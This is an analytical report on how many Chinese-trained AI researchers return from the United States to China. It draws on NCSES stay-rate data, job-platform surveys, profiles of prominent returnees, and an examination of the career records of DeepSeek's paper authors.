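The longest-running figures on who stays come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), an American government agency that surveys people who earned doctorates in the United States while on temporary visas. According to its latest results, published in *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), 83% of the Chinese citizens who graduated between 2017 and 2019 were still living in the United States on 1 February 2023, as were 85% of those who graduated between 2012 and 2014.

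NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) reports that of about 15,800 Chinese graduates, 13,150 (83%) were living in the United States and 2,700 were not. Some of the 2,700 will have gone to Canada, Singapore or elsewhere, so the share who returned to China must be below 17%.

Georgetown University researchers found that 90% of the 55,000 Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in early 2017 (reported in Axios, 2022). A fall from 90% to 83% means that the share living elsewhere rose by more than half, from 10% to 17%. Part of the difference may arise because the 90% figure covers sixteen years of graduates and the 83% figure covers three.

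Most of those who leave seem to do so when they graduate. NCSES also asks new graduates about their plans. Its *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026) reports that 81.8% of the Chinese citizens who graduated between 2016 and 2019 intended to stay in the United States, close to the 83% of 2017–19 graduates who were there in 2023. For the earlier group, 82.7% planned to stay and 85% were in the country about ten years later. Some graduates will have left despite planning to stay, but roughly as many stayed despite planning to leave.

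If so, graduates' plans are an early sign of where stay rates are heading, and among Chinese graduates the share planning to stay has begun to slip:

| Year of doctorate | Chinese graduates | Planned to stay | Number planning to stay | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–15 | 17,973 | 82.7% | about 14,900 | about 3,100 |
| 2016–19 | 21,735 | 81.8% | about 17,800 | about 4,000 |
| 2020–23 | 23,345 | 78.7% | about 18,400 | about 5,000 |

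The last two columns are calculated from the first three, and "all others" includes graduates who gave no answer. Between the first period and the last, the number planning to stay rose by almost a quarter, while the number in the last column rose by 60%. A journalist could use this table to report accurately either that more Chinese graduates than ever were staying in America or that far more were preparing to leave.

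### Is computer science different?

NCSES doesn't publish a stay rate for Chinese computer scientists. The closest figure covers graduates of all nationalities in computer and mathematical sciences. About five years after graduating, 75% were still in the United States, and after about ten years, 76% were.

The previous edition, NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024), recorded where people lived in 2021. Between that edition and the next, the five-year stay rate in computer science fell from 79% to 75%, while the ten-year rate rose from 63% to 76%. Neither change is a reliable guide to whether more people are staying or leaving, because NCSES has since changed how it classifies subjects and warns that figures for individual fields may not be comparable.

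Graduates' plans have been steadier. In computer and information sciences, 82.4% of those who finished between 2012 and 2015 intended to stay in the United States, as did 81.1% of those who finished between 2020 and 2023. These figures also cover all nationalities, so growth in the number of Indian students, who are more likely to stay, could hide a decline in the share of Chinese students who plan to.

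The government survey contacts only about a tenth of past graduates in each round, and those living abroad are less likely to be included or to reply, which makes it less reliable for counting people who leave. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead matched American doctoral theses from 1980 to 2019 with the graduates' later publications and used the addresses on those papers to see who had moved abroad. Across science and engineering, about 10% had left within five years, 20% within ten and 25% within fifteen. Among those with AI-related theses, between 20% and 30% had left within fifteen years.

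These figures cover graduates of every nationality, including Americans, so they don't give a return rate for Chinese researchers, but they do give a sense of how slowly departures accumulate. Of the 2015–19 graduates who had left after five years, about half went to Asia. Some 40% of those who moved to East and South Asia went to China, so roughly one in five of all those who left went there. China has been the most common destination since the mid-2000s. Shvadron and colleagues also found that the overall rate of leaving has been stable for decades, after accounting for the growing share of foreign students. Like the conference data, their method misses anyone who stops publishing.

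### Job platforms and students' plans

The most recent numbers come from recruitment companies. Newser's *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, gives two of them. Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment platform, reported that the number of recent graduates who returned to China for work grew by 12% in 2025. LinkedIn's 2025 survey of more than 1,000 Chinese students doing doctorates abroad found that 59% planned to return after graduating, up from 38% a year earlier.

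Zhaopin's figure is not specific to AI or to people returning from the United States. It also includes, for example, graduates returning from business degrees in Australia. It is also a growth rate without a starting number. If 50 established AI researchers were returning each year, a 12% rise would mean six more people.

The LinkedIn result is more striking, since plans rarely shift by 21 points in a year. Some of the change may be a real reaction to events in 2025, and some could come from a different mix of students answering the second time, such as more in Europe or more who were already looking for jobs in China. The result is hard to reconcile with the official American data, in which 78.7% of Chinese graduates planned to stay, unless opinion changed very quickly after 2023 or students in other countries are much keener to go home than those in the United States.

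The two surveys also reach students at different stages. NCSES surveys people who are finishing their doctorates, and 60% of the Chinese graduates of 2020–23 already had a definite commitment in the United States. A second-year student who answers the LinkedIn survey may be years away from a job offer.

Anecdotes fall in between. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stay and 30% return to China. That is close to The Economist's 28%, but it is one person's impression of a circle largely at the stage when leaving is most common.

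### How many people a year?

None of these sources gives the number of AI researchers who move from the United States to China each year. Applying the departure rate from the follow-up of 100 people to the number of Chinese-origin researchers now in the United States would give a rough estimate.

About 12% of authors in the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample were Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States. If the sample is representative, they made up about 3,100 of the conference's 25,677 authors. At an annual return rate of 1.7%, around 50 of them would go back to China each year. The wider range of 1% to 3% gives about 30 to 100.

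A broader definition of an AI researcher raises the estimate but doesn't change its scale. Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States, according to 凤凰网. If 36% of them are of Chinese origin, the same share as among the NeurIPS authors, that would mean about 5,000 people and 85 returns a year.

Departures among new graduates can be estimated separately. American universities award about 1,500 doctorates a year in computer and information sciences to students on temporary visas. If 36% of these students are Chinese, as in science and engineering as a whole, and a fifth of the Chinese students don't plan to stay, a little over 100 Chinese computer scientists a year would leave around graduation. Only some of them work on AI, and some are already counted in the estimate of 50, because doctoral students also publish at NeurIPS.

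The likely total is between several dozen and a couple of hundred people a year. Each step in the calculation involves a guess, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the total to reach the thousands. Reports that mention thousands usually cover every field. Stanford's count of 1,409 returning scientists in 2022 is even broader, because it included any ethnically Chinese scientist whose affiliation moved to China from any other country, according to Times Higher Education.

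The estimate also helps readers judge news stories. Suppose headhunters or journalists can name 30 AI researchers who moved from the United States to China in the past year. That would be about 1% of the 3,100, no more than we would expect in an ordinary year based on the follow-up. It could still be a real increase if the same headhunters or journalists, counting the same way, had found only three the year before. But a recruiter's count can also grow because the recruiter has more clients, or because Chinese companies have started paying agencies to find people who would once have returned on their own.

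By the same scaling, about 10,400 of the conference's authors worked in China in 2025, so 50 returnees a year from the United States would increase that number by about half a percent.

### Which data could show an effect of recent policies?

Much of the debate is about whether American policy since January 2025 has driven researchers out, but most of the good data are too old to show this.

| Source | Who it covers | Result | Latest data | Could it show an effect of 2025–26 policies? |
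|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors in America in 2019 | 10% in China | 2025 | Only a very large one |
| The Economist | Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees | 28% in China | December 2025 | Partly, mixed with earlier returns |
| NCSES, stay rates | Chinese citizens with American doctorates from 2017–19 | 17% outside America | February 2023 | No |
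| NCSES, plans | Chinese citizens with American doctorates from 2020–23 | 21% without plans to stay | 2023 | No |
| Shvadron and colleagues | American doctorates related to AI, all nationalities | 20–30% abroad within 15 years | 2024 | No |
| Zhaopin, in Newser | Recent graduates returning to China | Up 12% | 2025 | Yes, but not for AI alone |
| LinkedIn, in Newser | Chinese doctoral students abroad | 59% plan to return | 2025 | Yes, but only on plans |

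The sources with recent data therefore have the least information about AI researchers in the United States. CNN's tally of departing scientists is also recent, but it lists only known cases, few of them AI researchers.

Everyone in the survey had answered by 2023, so the results can't show whether the Trump administration's later measures have done harm. Even so, people sometimes quote the 83% stay rate as proof that they haven't, and the fall from 90% as proof that they have. The decline since the Georgetown study happened under earlier policies, during the pandemic, and while Chinese universities and companies were improving.

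The next rounds of the same studies should provide better evidence. The government survey runs every two years, and NCSES published its first results on 2023 residence in February 2025. On that schedule, figures for 2025 would appear in early 2027, and even those would cover only the beginning of the period. Repeating the follow-up with a larger group would be quicker. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample includes about 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in America, enough to distinguish a 2% annual departure rate from a 4% one after a single year.

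## Which prominent researchers have returned, and to what jobs?

Most press reports of a reverse brain drain rely on the same few researchers. The three best known are Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, Wu Yonghui, who left Google for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. Their moves are very different. Yang returned to China in 2019, just after finishing his doctorate, Yao had been at OpenAI for only about a year, and Wu may still live in California.

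| Researcher | Left | Joined | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | Carnegie Mellon, after a doctorate | Founded Moonshot AI in 2023 | 2019 |
| Song-Chun Zhu | University of California, Los Angeles, as a professor | Peking University | 2020 |
| Wu Yonghui | Google DeepMind, as a vice president of research | ByteDance, as head of basic AI research | February 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI, as a researcher | Tencent, as chief AI scientist | Left in September 2025, new post announced in December |
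| Tian Yonglong | OpenAI, as a researcher | Tencent, to work on models that handle images and text | Reported in July 2026 |
| Ling Haibin | Stony Brook University, as a professor | Westlake University, Hangzhou | Reported in 2026 |

### Yang Zhilin and the choice of a first job

Yang earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and finished his doctorate in four years. By then he had worked at Facebook's AI lab and at Google Brain, a Google AI research group, and had co-written two influential papers on language models. According to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg article, when his supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive replied that Yang could work for Apple in Beijing.

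Yang turned down Apple and passed up Google, Meta and a possible postdoctoral post at Stanford or MIT, according to וולמן (2026), in *עוד גאון AI עזב את ארה"ב*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet. Some people guessed that American immigration policy and suspicion of Chinese scientists had put him off, but people close to him said he had always wanted to start an AI company in China and believed he would regret it for life if he didn't. The Apple offer makes their account more plausible, because it would have let Yang live in Beijing while working for an American company.

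The ynet headline about "another AI genius" leaving the United States appeared in July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and seven years after Yang finished at Carnegie Mellon. His departure became news because of what his company did later. Moonshot raised money that summer at a valuation of $35 billion and has applied to list in Hong Kong. Many of the researchers he hired had studied with him at Tsinghua, so even this returnee's company owes a lot to friendships made at a Chinese university.

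Yang and Pan Zizheng both left before the present race between AI companies began. They went home at the start of their careers, and neither gave up a senior American job. *The Great AI Return* (2026), an AI Domain News blog post that retells a feature from the Singapore magazine ThinkChina, says that Pan chose DeepSeek over Nvidia in 2023, when DeepSeek was little known.

### Wu Yonghui may not have moved to China

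Wu gave up a job at Google after 17 years there. He had joined in 2008, after a first degree at Nanjing University and a doctorate at the University of California, Riverside. He led the team behind Google's neural machine translation system, and The Information describes him as one of the key researchers in charge of Gemini.

Wu Yonghui reportedly started at ByteDance on 17 February 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui*. He leads basic research at Seed, the department that builds ByteDance's AI models, and reports to the chief executive, Liang Rubo, as does the head of TikTok. According to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*, several team leaders who had reported to Seed's existing head, Zhu Wenjia, now report to Wu, including the director of ByteDance's AI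 Lab and the engineer who led development of Doubao, ByteDance's main language model.

It is less clear that Wu went back to China. Tech Buzz China's profile *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (June 2026) labels him a "returnee" but gives his location as San Jose. Lopez, in *Wu Yonghui joins ByteDance from Google*, also wrote that he would work from California. Neither source is strong, but they agree. If they are right, Wu is one of the most senior people a Chinese AI lab has ever hired from an American one, but he isn't a returnee.

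Where Wu lives may make little difference to ByteDance, because he can direct the research of Seed's roughly 1,500 staff and apply what he learned on Gemini from an office in San Jose. Other researchers may also work for Seed from the United States, since ByteDance was recruiting nearly 100 people there for the team in February 2026, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance expands hiring for US AI team*.

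### From OpenAI to Tencent

Yao Shunyu is the clearest recent case of a researcher leaving a leading American lab for a top job in China. He grew up in Hefei, studied at Tsinghua and earned a doctorate at Princeton. He is best known for his work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. That work includes ReAct, a method in which a model reasons before each action, and SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether models can fix bugs in real software. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and helped build its first agent products.

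Yao left OpenAI in September 2025. According to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), Tencent named him chief AI scientist on 17 December, reporting to its president, Martin Lau. He also runs two new departments, one for large language models and one for the computing systems that support them.

When Bloomberg first reported the hire, Chinese media speculated that his pay could exceed 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. Tencent called the figure a rumour on its official WeChat account but gave no other, according to The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI*. Little evidence supports the figure, and if it was too high, we don't know by how much. Pay at that level would have been exceptional for China. More than a year later, ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) put the top annual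 packages there at 20 million yuan, though the rumoured sum may have covered several years.

Yao didn't comment on the move at the time. He has since argued that China's main opportunity lies in AI for consumers, and that Tencent has an advantage because so many people already use WeChat. That may explain why he chose Tencent, but not why he left America.

Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, is easily confused with another Yao Shunyu who also studied at Tsinghua. The other Yao trained as a physicist and moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, so he changed jobs within the American industry. Confusing the two can lead readers to think that Tencent's chief scientist came from Anthropic, or to count one return as two. Caixin avoids this by calling the Tencent scientist "Vinces" Yao.

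Tencent hired a second former OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, in the summer of 2026, according to a person at Tencent cited in *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* (Zheng, 2026). Tian has degrees from Tsinghua, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and MIT. He worked at Google until May 2024 and joined OpenAI that October, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He has given no public reason for leaving.

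Tian and Yao worked together at OpenAI for almost a year, so Yao may well have helped to recruit him. Similarly, Qiao Siyuan, a Google DeepMind researcher, joined ByteDance soon after Wu did. If senior hires bring former colleagues with them, one prominent researcher's departure could lead several lesser-known researchers to leave too.

Even so, Tencent has recruited far more people from China's own industry. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed in the year to November 2026, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews. That is about 15 times the number known to have joined Tencent from OpenAI. One of the recruits from Seed, Feng Jiashi, now heads Tencent's team for models that combine text, images and other data.

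Press lists also include Zhou Hao, who went from Google DeepMind to Alibaba, a company known for its large language models. Other researchers on the lists include Luo Jianlan, who joined AgiBot, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, and Roger Jiang, who left OpenAI for a robotics start-up.

### The professors

Academic returns get more coverage than industrial ones, but few involve AI. *Times Higher Education* counted more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists who left American posts for China in the first part of 2026. Its latest example was Chen Ye, a specialist in semiconductor quality control who went to Zhejiang University.

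The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) is a similar list, and two of the people on it are AI scientists. Ling Haibin, who created the first mobile app for identifying plants, left Stony Brook University in New York for a full-time job at Westlake, a young research university in Hangzhou. Liang Jie is a computer vision specialist whose work at Microsoft twenty years ago was used in Windows Media Player and Blu-ray discs. Most of the others study subjects such as black holes, memory chips and the sense of smell in fruit flies. The list also includes Omar Yaghi, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who will lead an AI-driven research centre at Tsinghua, but he isn't a returnee because he isn't from China.

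The newspaper reports that the dozens of scientists who left America and Britain in 2026 gave reasons including a shortage of funding and too few chances for Chinese academics to lead projects. These complaints about university careers would not apply in the same way to Wu, who was already a vice president at Google.

Two other AI professors in the coverage made similar moves. Song-Chun Zhu left Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020, well before the recent headlines, and Guo-Jun Qi, who once taught at the University of Central Florida, now works at Westlake. None of these four professors left a company that was building frontier models, so they can't tell a Chinese lab how OpenAI or Google trained its latest system. They can still contribute to Chinese AI by training students, but that takes years.

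### Researchers who went the other way

Some researchers have left Chinese companies for American employers, but they get much less attention. Li Lei returned to Chinese industry after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Feng's *Brain behind TikTok's AI engine quits to join the University of California* reports that he ran ByteDance's AI Lab from 2016 and left in 2021 to become a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The China Project's *TikTok brain drain as head of AI lab leaves ByteDance?* places him among a string of Chinese scientists who were leaving companies for universities, where they felt less pressure to make money, so he may have cared more about the kind of job than the country.

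ByteDance lost two more former Google researchers in 2025. Qiao, who had joined early that year, was at Meta by November. Jiang Lu, who had led Google's VideoPoet video model before joining ByteDance in February 2024, went to Apple. TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025) reports both moves but not where either man had been working. If they were in one of ByteDance's American offices, neither had to move between the United States and China.

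A list of returnees from spring 2025 could have included Qiao, but it would have been out of date before the end of the year. Newspapers that report a famous scientist's return have little reason to check a year later whether the scientist stayed.

### How representative are the famous cases?

These cases show that Chinese companies are willing to put people from American labs in charge. ByteDance rearranged its reporting lines around Wu, and Tencent made a 28-year-old the head of two departments. A research leader at these companies can also have a large effect. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews estimates that only about a dozen companies in China can still afford to train large general-purpose models from scratch.

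Journalists choose to cover returnees who are prominent, so press coverage can't show that returnees in general are senior. The follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang is better evidence because they didn't pick people for their later fame. Four of their ten returnees were founders or company leaders, which fits the press coverage, although the sample is tiny.

These names are very weak evidence of how many people return. They account for about a dozen moves over seven years, while the total is probably around 50 returns a year. The dates also don't show that returns are speeding up, because reporters began to look for returnees after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 and were bound to find more of the people who moved after that date.

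The Bloomberg article relies on a few cases, though the headline of its Chinese summary is that AI talent is going home in droves. Apart from Yang, the main case is an entrepreneur with an undergraduate degree from Berkeley who lives in Singapore and spends half his time in Beijing. The third is a researcher, unnamed in the summary, who studied at MIT while living apart from his wife and then joined Z.ai, one of China's leading AI labs. He said on a podcast that he went back for his wife. He is probably closer to the typical returnee than Wu or Yao, since most people who leave America seem to go around the time they graduate.

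## How far do the leading labs in each country rely on these researchers?

DeepSeek relies mainly on people who trained in China. It seems to be the only Chinese lab whose staff anyone has studied in detail. Over half of its authors with traceable careers have never had an affiliation abroad, and fewer than a third have had one in the United States. American labs depend more on researchers of Chinese origin than DeepSeek does on researchers with American experience. Published figures for the Chinese-origin share of American labs' researchers run from 15% to 64%, depending on the lab and on who counts as staff.

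### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers?

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reconstructs where the people named on DeepSeek's first five main papers had worked. It uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that records the institutions printed on each author's papers, year by year, and how often other researchers have cited them. In June 2026, Zegart and Johnston published an update for the Hoover Institution that added the papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4.

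| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |
| Core team members with only Chinese affiliations | 14 of the 28 with data | 10 of 31 |

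The core team is the 31 people named on every paper. The 80 authors with an American affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Of the authors who have moved between countries, 70.3% are now in China.

Most of the American stays were short. Of the 49 people in the 2025 study who had been in the United States, 31 had an American affiliation for only one year, which could mean a single paper written during a visit. The other 18, or 9% of the authors with known affiliations, had one for two years or more.

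People who stayed longer were no more likely to settle in the United States. In 2025, six of the nine who had spent at least five years in the United States had left, about the same proportion as in the whole group of 49. The update again found no link between length of stay and return, but it included only 13 long stays, so it could have missed a fairly strong link. The sample also leaves out nearly everyone who stayed to work for an American company.

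### Can we trust the career records?

Some of the career records in the study look wrong. The American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. They also include ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. Many papers print these last two names on the front page, so OpenAlex may have mistaken them for employers.

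The records of some well-known staff are odd too. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is recorded as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, though he is generally reported to have studied in Hangzhou and made his career in China. Zegart and Johnston also give Wang Peiyi, Wang Bingxuan and Ge Ruiqi as examples of researchers who went to America and stayed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists all three among the research and engineering staff, and the two Wangs were on all five earlier papers. They could be working for DeepSeek from America, but it is more likely that OpenAlex has mixed up their records with other people's.

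OpenAlex often has trouble telling apart people who share a name. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, compared its profiles with checked lists of papers for 900 researchers each from China, the United States and Europe. In electronics and information science, the profiles contained over 90% of the papers they should have. But in all three regions, they also included other people's papers. For example, Zhao and Chen found three unrelated sets of institutions under the name Zhang Zhiguo, which probably belonged to three different people.

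When OpenAlex merges a DeepSeek engineer's record with that of a namesake in America, the engineer gains a false American affiliation and the namesake's citations. Such errors would make the group with American experience look larger and more accomplished than it is. *The myth of the academic superstar* describes the same problem in rankings of highly cited academics, where many of the top names turned out to be several people combined, sometimes dozens or hundreds.

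Zegart and Johnston name three of the nine people with long American stays, and all three could be cases of mistaken identity. Zhang Minghua is listed as having spent more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where an atmospheric scientist has the same name. Xie Zhenda is listed with eight years in the United States, including time at Optica, a society for optics researchers. The third is listed only as B. Zhang, and Zhang is one of the most common surnames in China.

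The number of core team members who had never been affiliated abroad also changed, falling from 14 to 10 between the two rounds. Anyone named on all seven papers must have been named on the first five, so the two rounds should cover largely the same people. Four of them are unlikely to have taken up their first foreign post while working on every DeepSeek paper. It is more likely that their OpenAlex records changed.

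This makes it hard to interpret the rise in the share of authors with American experience, from 24% to 30%. DeepSeek may have hired more returnees after it became famous, or OpenAlex may have added American affiliations, correctly or not, to the records of people who already worked there.

Other errors have the opposite effect. Someone who took a master's degree in Boston without publishing anything would look as if they had never left China. The affiliations of 85 authors are also unknown. The share of all 356 authors who never left China would be 65% if none of those 85 had ever been abroad, and 41% if all of them had. The true figure is probably nearer 65%. In the 2025 study, the 85 averaged only 4.4 publications each, so they were probably junior and had had less time to work abroad.

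Not all of the 356 are researchers. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model credits 197 people, of whom 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. DeepSeek's first paper thanked 53 people in such roles without listing them as authors, though 40 of them became authors of later papers. Some of the growth in the author list may therefore come from DeepSeek crediting more of its staff.

### Would DeepSeek have managed without its returnees?

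The study supports the conclusion that people trained in China are enough to build a frontier model, since they make up most of DeepSeek's staff. But it also supports the conclusion that the minority who trained in America are disproportionately important, because they brought back skills that their colleagues then learned. Zegart and Johnston lean towards both views, calling DeepSeek a story of "homegrown capacity" but describing the researchers with American experience as central contributors.

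The best evidence for the first view comes from The Economist, which found that none of the core contributors to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, had a degree from outside China. DeepSeek listed 18 of the people credited on the R1 paper as core contributors, and these should be the people who did the most important work. Brookings goes further, saying that a team "entirely educated in China" built the model, but The Economist's finding doesn't support that because it covers only those 18.

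Researchers without a foreign degree may still have foreign experience. OpenAlex lists American affiliations for at least three of the core contributors: Guo Daya at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Zhu Qihao at Carnegie Mellon and Shao Zhihong at the University of Michigan. If these records are right, they probably reflect visits during Chinese doctorates, though a year in a good American lab could still teach someone a lot.

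The case for the second view rests largely on citations, which are weak evidence here even without the problem of merged names. Citations build up with age, and people who go abroad tend to be older than those who have just graduated. Strong students are also more likely to get a place in America, so they might have been heavily cited wherever they worked. The counts also include citations of DeepSeek's own 2025 papers, which are part of the reason the median for all its authors more than doubled in a year.

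A better test is whether people with American experience are over-represented in the core team. In 2025 they were, slightly. Eight of the 28 core members with known affiliations (29%) had been in the United States, compared with 24% of all authors, a difference of about one person. The 2026 figures suggest a larger role for returnees from all countries, since up to 21 of the 31 core members had been abroad, but this depends on the records that changed strangely between the two rounds.

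The available evidence somewhat favors the view that home-trained researchers suffice, at least at DeepSeek. But a single returnee could have had a large influence that author lists would hardly show. DeepSeek-V3.2 lists its authors alphabetically by first name within each type of work, so their order doesn't indicate how much each person contributed.

Settling the question would require checking the authors' CVs by hand and finding out who first proposed the methods that made DeepSeek's models cheap and capable. If the ideas came mostly from people who had worked in American labs, the small number of returnees would understate how much DeepSeek relied on them. It would also help to study what happens after such people leave, since a team that carries on as before has either learned what they knew or never needed it.

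Some of DeepSeek's authors were experienced researchers, though much of the early press coverage portrayed them all as beginners. In the 2025 study, their median h-index was 7, which means a typical author had seven papers with at least seven citations each. The median was 6 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 model. An engineer can do excellent work at a lab without publishing much, so these figures mostly show that neither company's list is full of famous academics.

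### Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

Nobody seems to have published a similar study of Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team, ByteDance or Tencent. The evidence on these companies is mostly about their leaders. Nikkei Asia names Yang Zhilin at Moonshot and Yao Shunyu at Tencent as returnees who already direct AI development in China. We can infer little from this about how many of the hundreds of people under them are also returnees.

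The available headcounts, such as the 992 AI researchers at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba in the report cited by zhangxinyue, don't include the researchers' backgrounds. Tencent's two known recruits from OpenAI would be about 0.2% of its total. But that share excludes people who returned straight after an American doctorate without making the news, and they are probably the larger group.

About one in six Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors working in China has a foreign graduate degree. If the same share held at Tencent and Alibaba, Tencent would have roughly 165 such people among its 992 researchers, and Alibaba would have about 105. These estimates include people with degrees from Britain, Singapore and other countries as well as the United States. The real numbers could be much higher, because big companies can pay more than universities, or lower, because many of their researchers are recent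 Chinese graduates.

A proper count would not be very difficult. Several Chinese labs name the contributors to their models, so a researcher could repeat the DeepSeek study for them, preferably with CVs instead of OpenAlex profiles. A count would be especially useful for ByteDance, which employs AI researchers in California as well as China. Some of its most experienced people may have worked in American labs without ever returning to China.

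### Chinese-origin researchers at American labs

Among NeurIPS authors who work in the United States, people with Chinese first degrees are now about as numerous as people with American ones.

| First degree from | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27% | 38% | about 35% |
| United States | 31% | 37% | about 35% |
| Elsewhere | 42% | 25% | about 30% |

The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang. The 2022 figures are MacroPolo's, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, and the 2025 figures come from The Economist. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two. The Carnegie Endowment estimates almost the same share for China in 2025 as The Economist does, 36%, up four percentage points from its revised figure for 2022.

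The main change since 2019 is that countries other than the United States and China supply a smaller share of the elite researchers at American institutions. In MacroPolo's 2022 edition, researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of this group, up from 58% in 2019. The United States had therefore become more dependent on China, its main rival in AI. The 2022 sample was small, though, and the combined share in The Economist's 2025 count is lower, at about 70%.

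These percentages cover universities as well as companies, and many people who build frontier models don't publish. The evidence for the companies themselves comes mainly from three lists of names, two from Meta and one from OpenAI.

Meta's new superintelligence lab has the highest reported share of researchers from China. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, by Metz and Tan in the New York Times, cites a memo naming the first 11 researchers to join in June 2025. All were immigrants, and seven (64%) were born in China. The Economist reported that a leaked list of the lab's staff described half of them as from China. Meta had hired many of these people from rivals, so the lists also suggest who was doing valued work at other American labs.

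Meta chose this group for a special project, so its makeup doesn't show that half of Meta's AI staff are Chinese. But Metz and Tan found signs that the company's wider AI division relies on Chinese researchers too. New employees hear a joke that they should know both Mandarin and Hack, the programming language Meta's programmers use.

At OpenAI, the known share is much lower. The Economist looked up 483 people credited on GPT-5 and found that 15% of them had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

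Much of the gap between OpenAI's 15% and Meta's 50% may come from how the lists were made. The GPT-5 credits include staff in marketing, design and management, who are less likely to have studied in China. If only half of the 483 people credited were researchers and engineers, and all 72 were among them, their share of that half would be 30%. Meta's figures also include people born in China who took all their degrees in America, which OpenAI's do not. OpenAI may still employ fewer Chinese researchers than Meta does.

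Weaker evidence suggests the opposite. 凤凰网 describes a social media discussion that followed OpenAI's presentation of a new image model in April 2026. Judging by appearance, viewers estimated that at least half of the young Asian researchers around Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were ethnically Chinese. Some of those researchers may have grown up in California.

There seem to be no comparable figures for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which is a serious gap because they make two of the leading families of American models. Going by the conference figures, perhaps a third of their researchers could be of Chinese origin, but the companies' security rules and hiring habits may make them quite different from the universities that dominate the sample.

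Judging by the available numbers, American labs would still lose more from a complete separation than DeepSeek would. If DeepSeek had never hired anyone with American experience, it would have had to replace at most 30% of its traceable authors, or about 9% if we exclude people who spent just one year in America. An American lab with a typical mix of researchers would have had to replace over a third of them. DeepSeek could also keep using published American research, whoever it employed.

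### Papers written across the Pacific

Labs can benefit from researchers in the other country without hiring them, by writing papers with them. Since 2018, the United States and China have worked together on AI research more often than any other two countries, according to figures that Metz and Tan cite from alphaXiv, a company that tracks new papers. Microsoft shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 prominent papers, and Meta on at least 28.

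Microsoft's total is so high partly because it has long run research labs in China. Their best-known result is ResNet, a design for training very deep neural networks that He Kaiming and his colleagues developed in Beijing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Nature found the ResNet paper to be the most cited of this century. He Kaiming took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong, and later became a professor at MIT and a scientist at Google DeepMind. Microsoft had therefore benefited from his work for years before he moved to America.

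Joint papers are nevertheless a small part of the field. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, which Knight carried out for Wired using an AI coding tool, found that 141 of the papers at the 2025 conference were collaborations between American and Chinese labs. The year before, it was 134 out of 4,497, so the joint share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

Researchers disagree about what these falling shares mean. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields (2026)* links a decline in international collaboration in machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to fewer partnerships between China and the United States, which it attributes to political tension. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that joint AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021.

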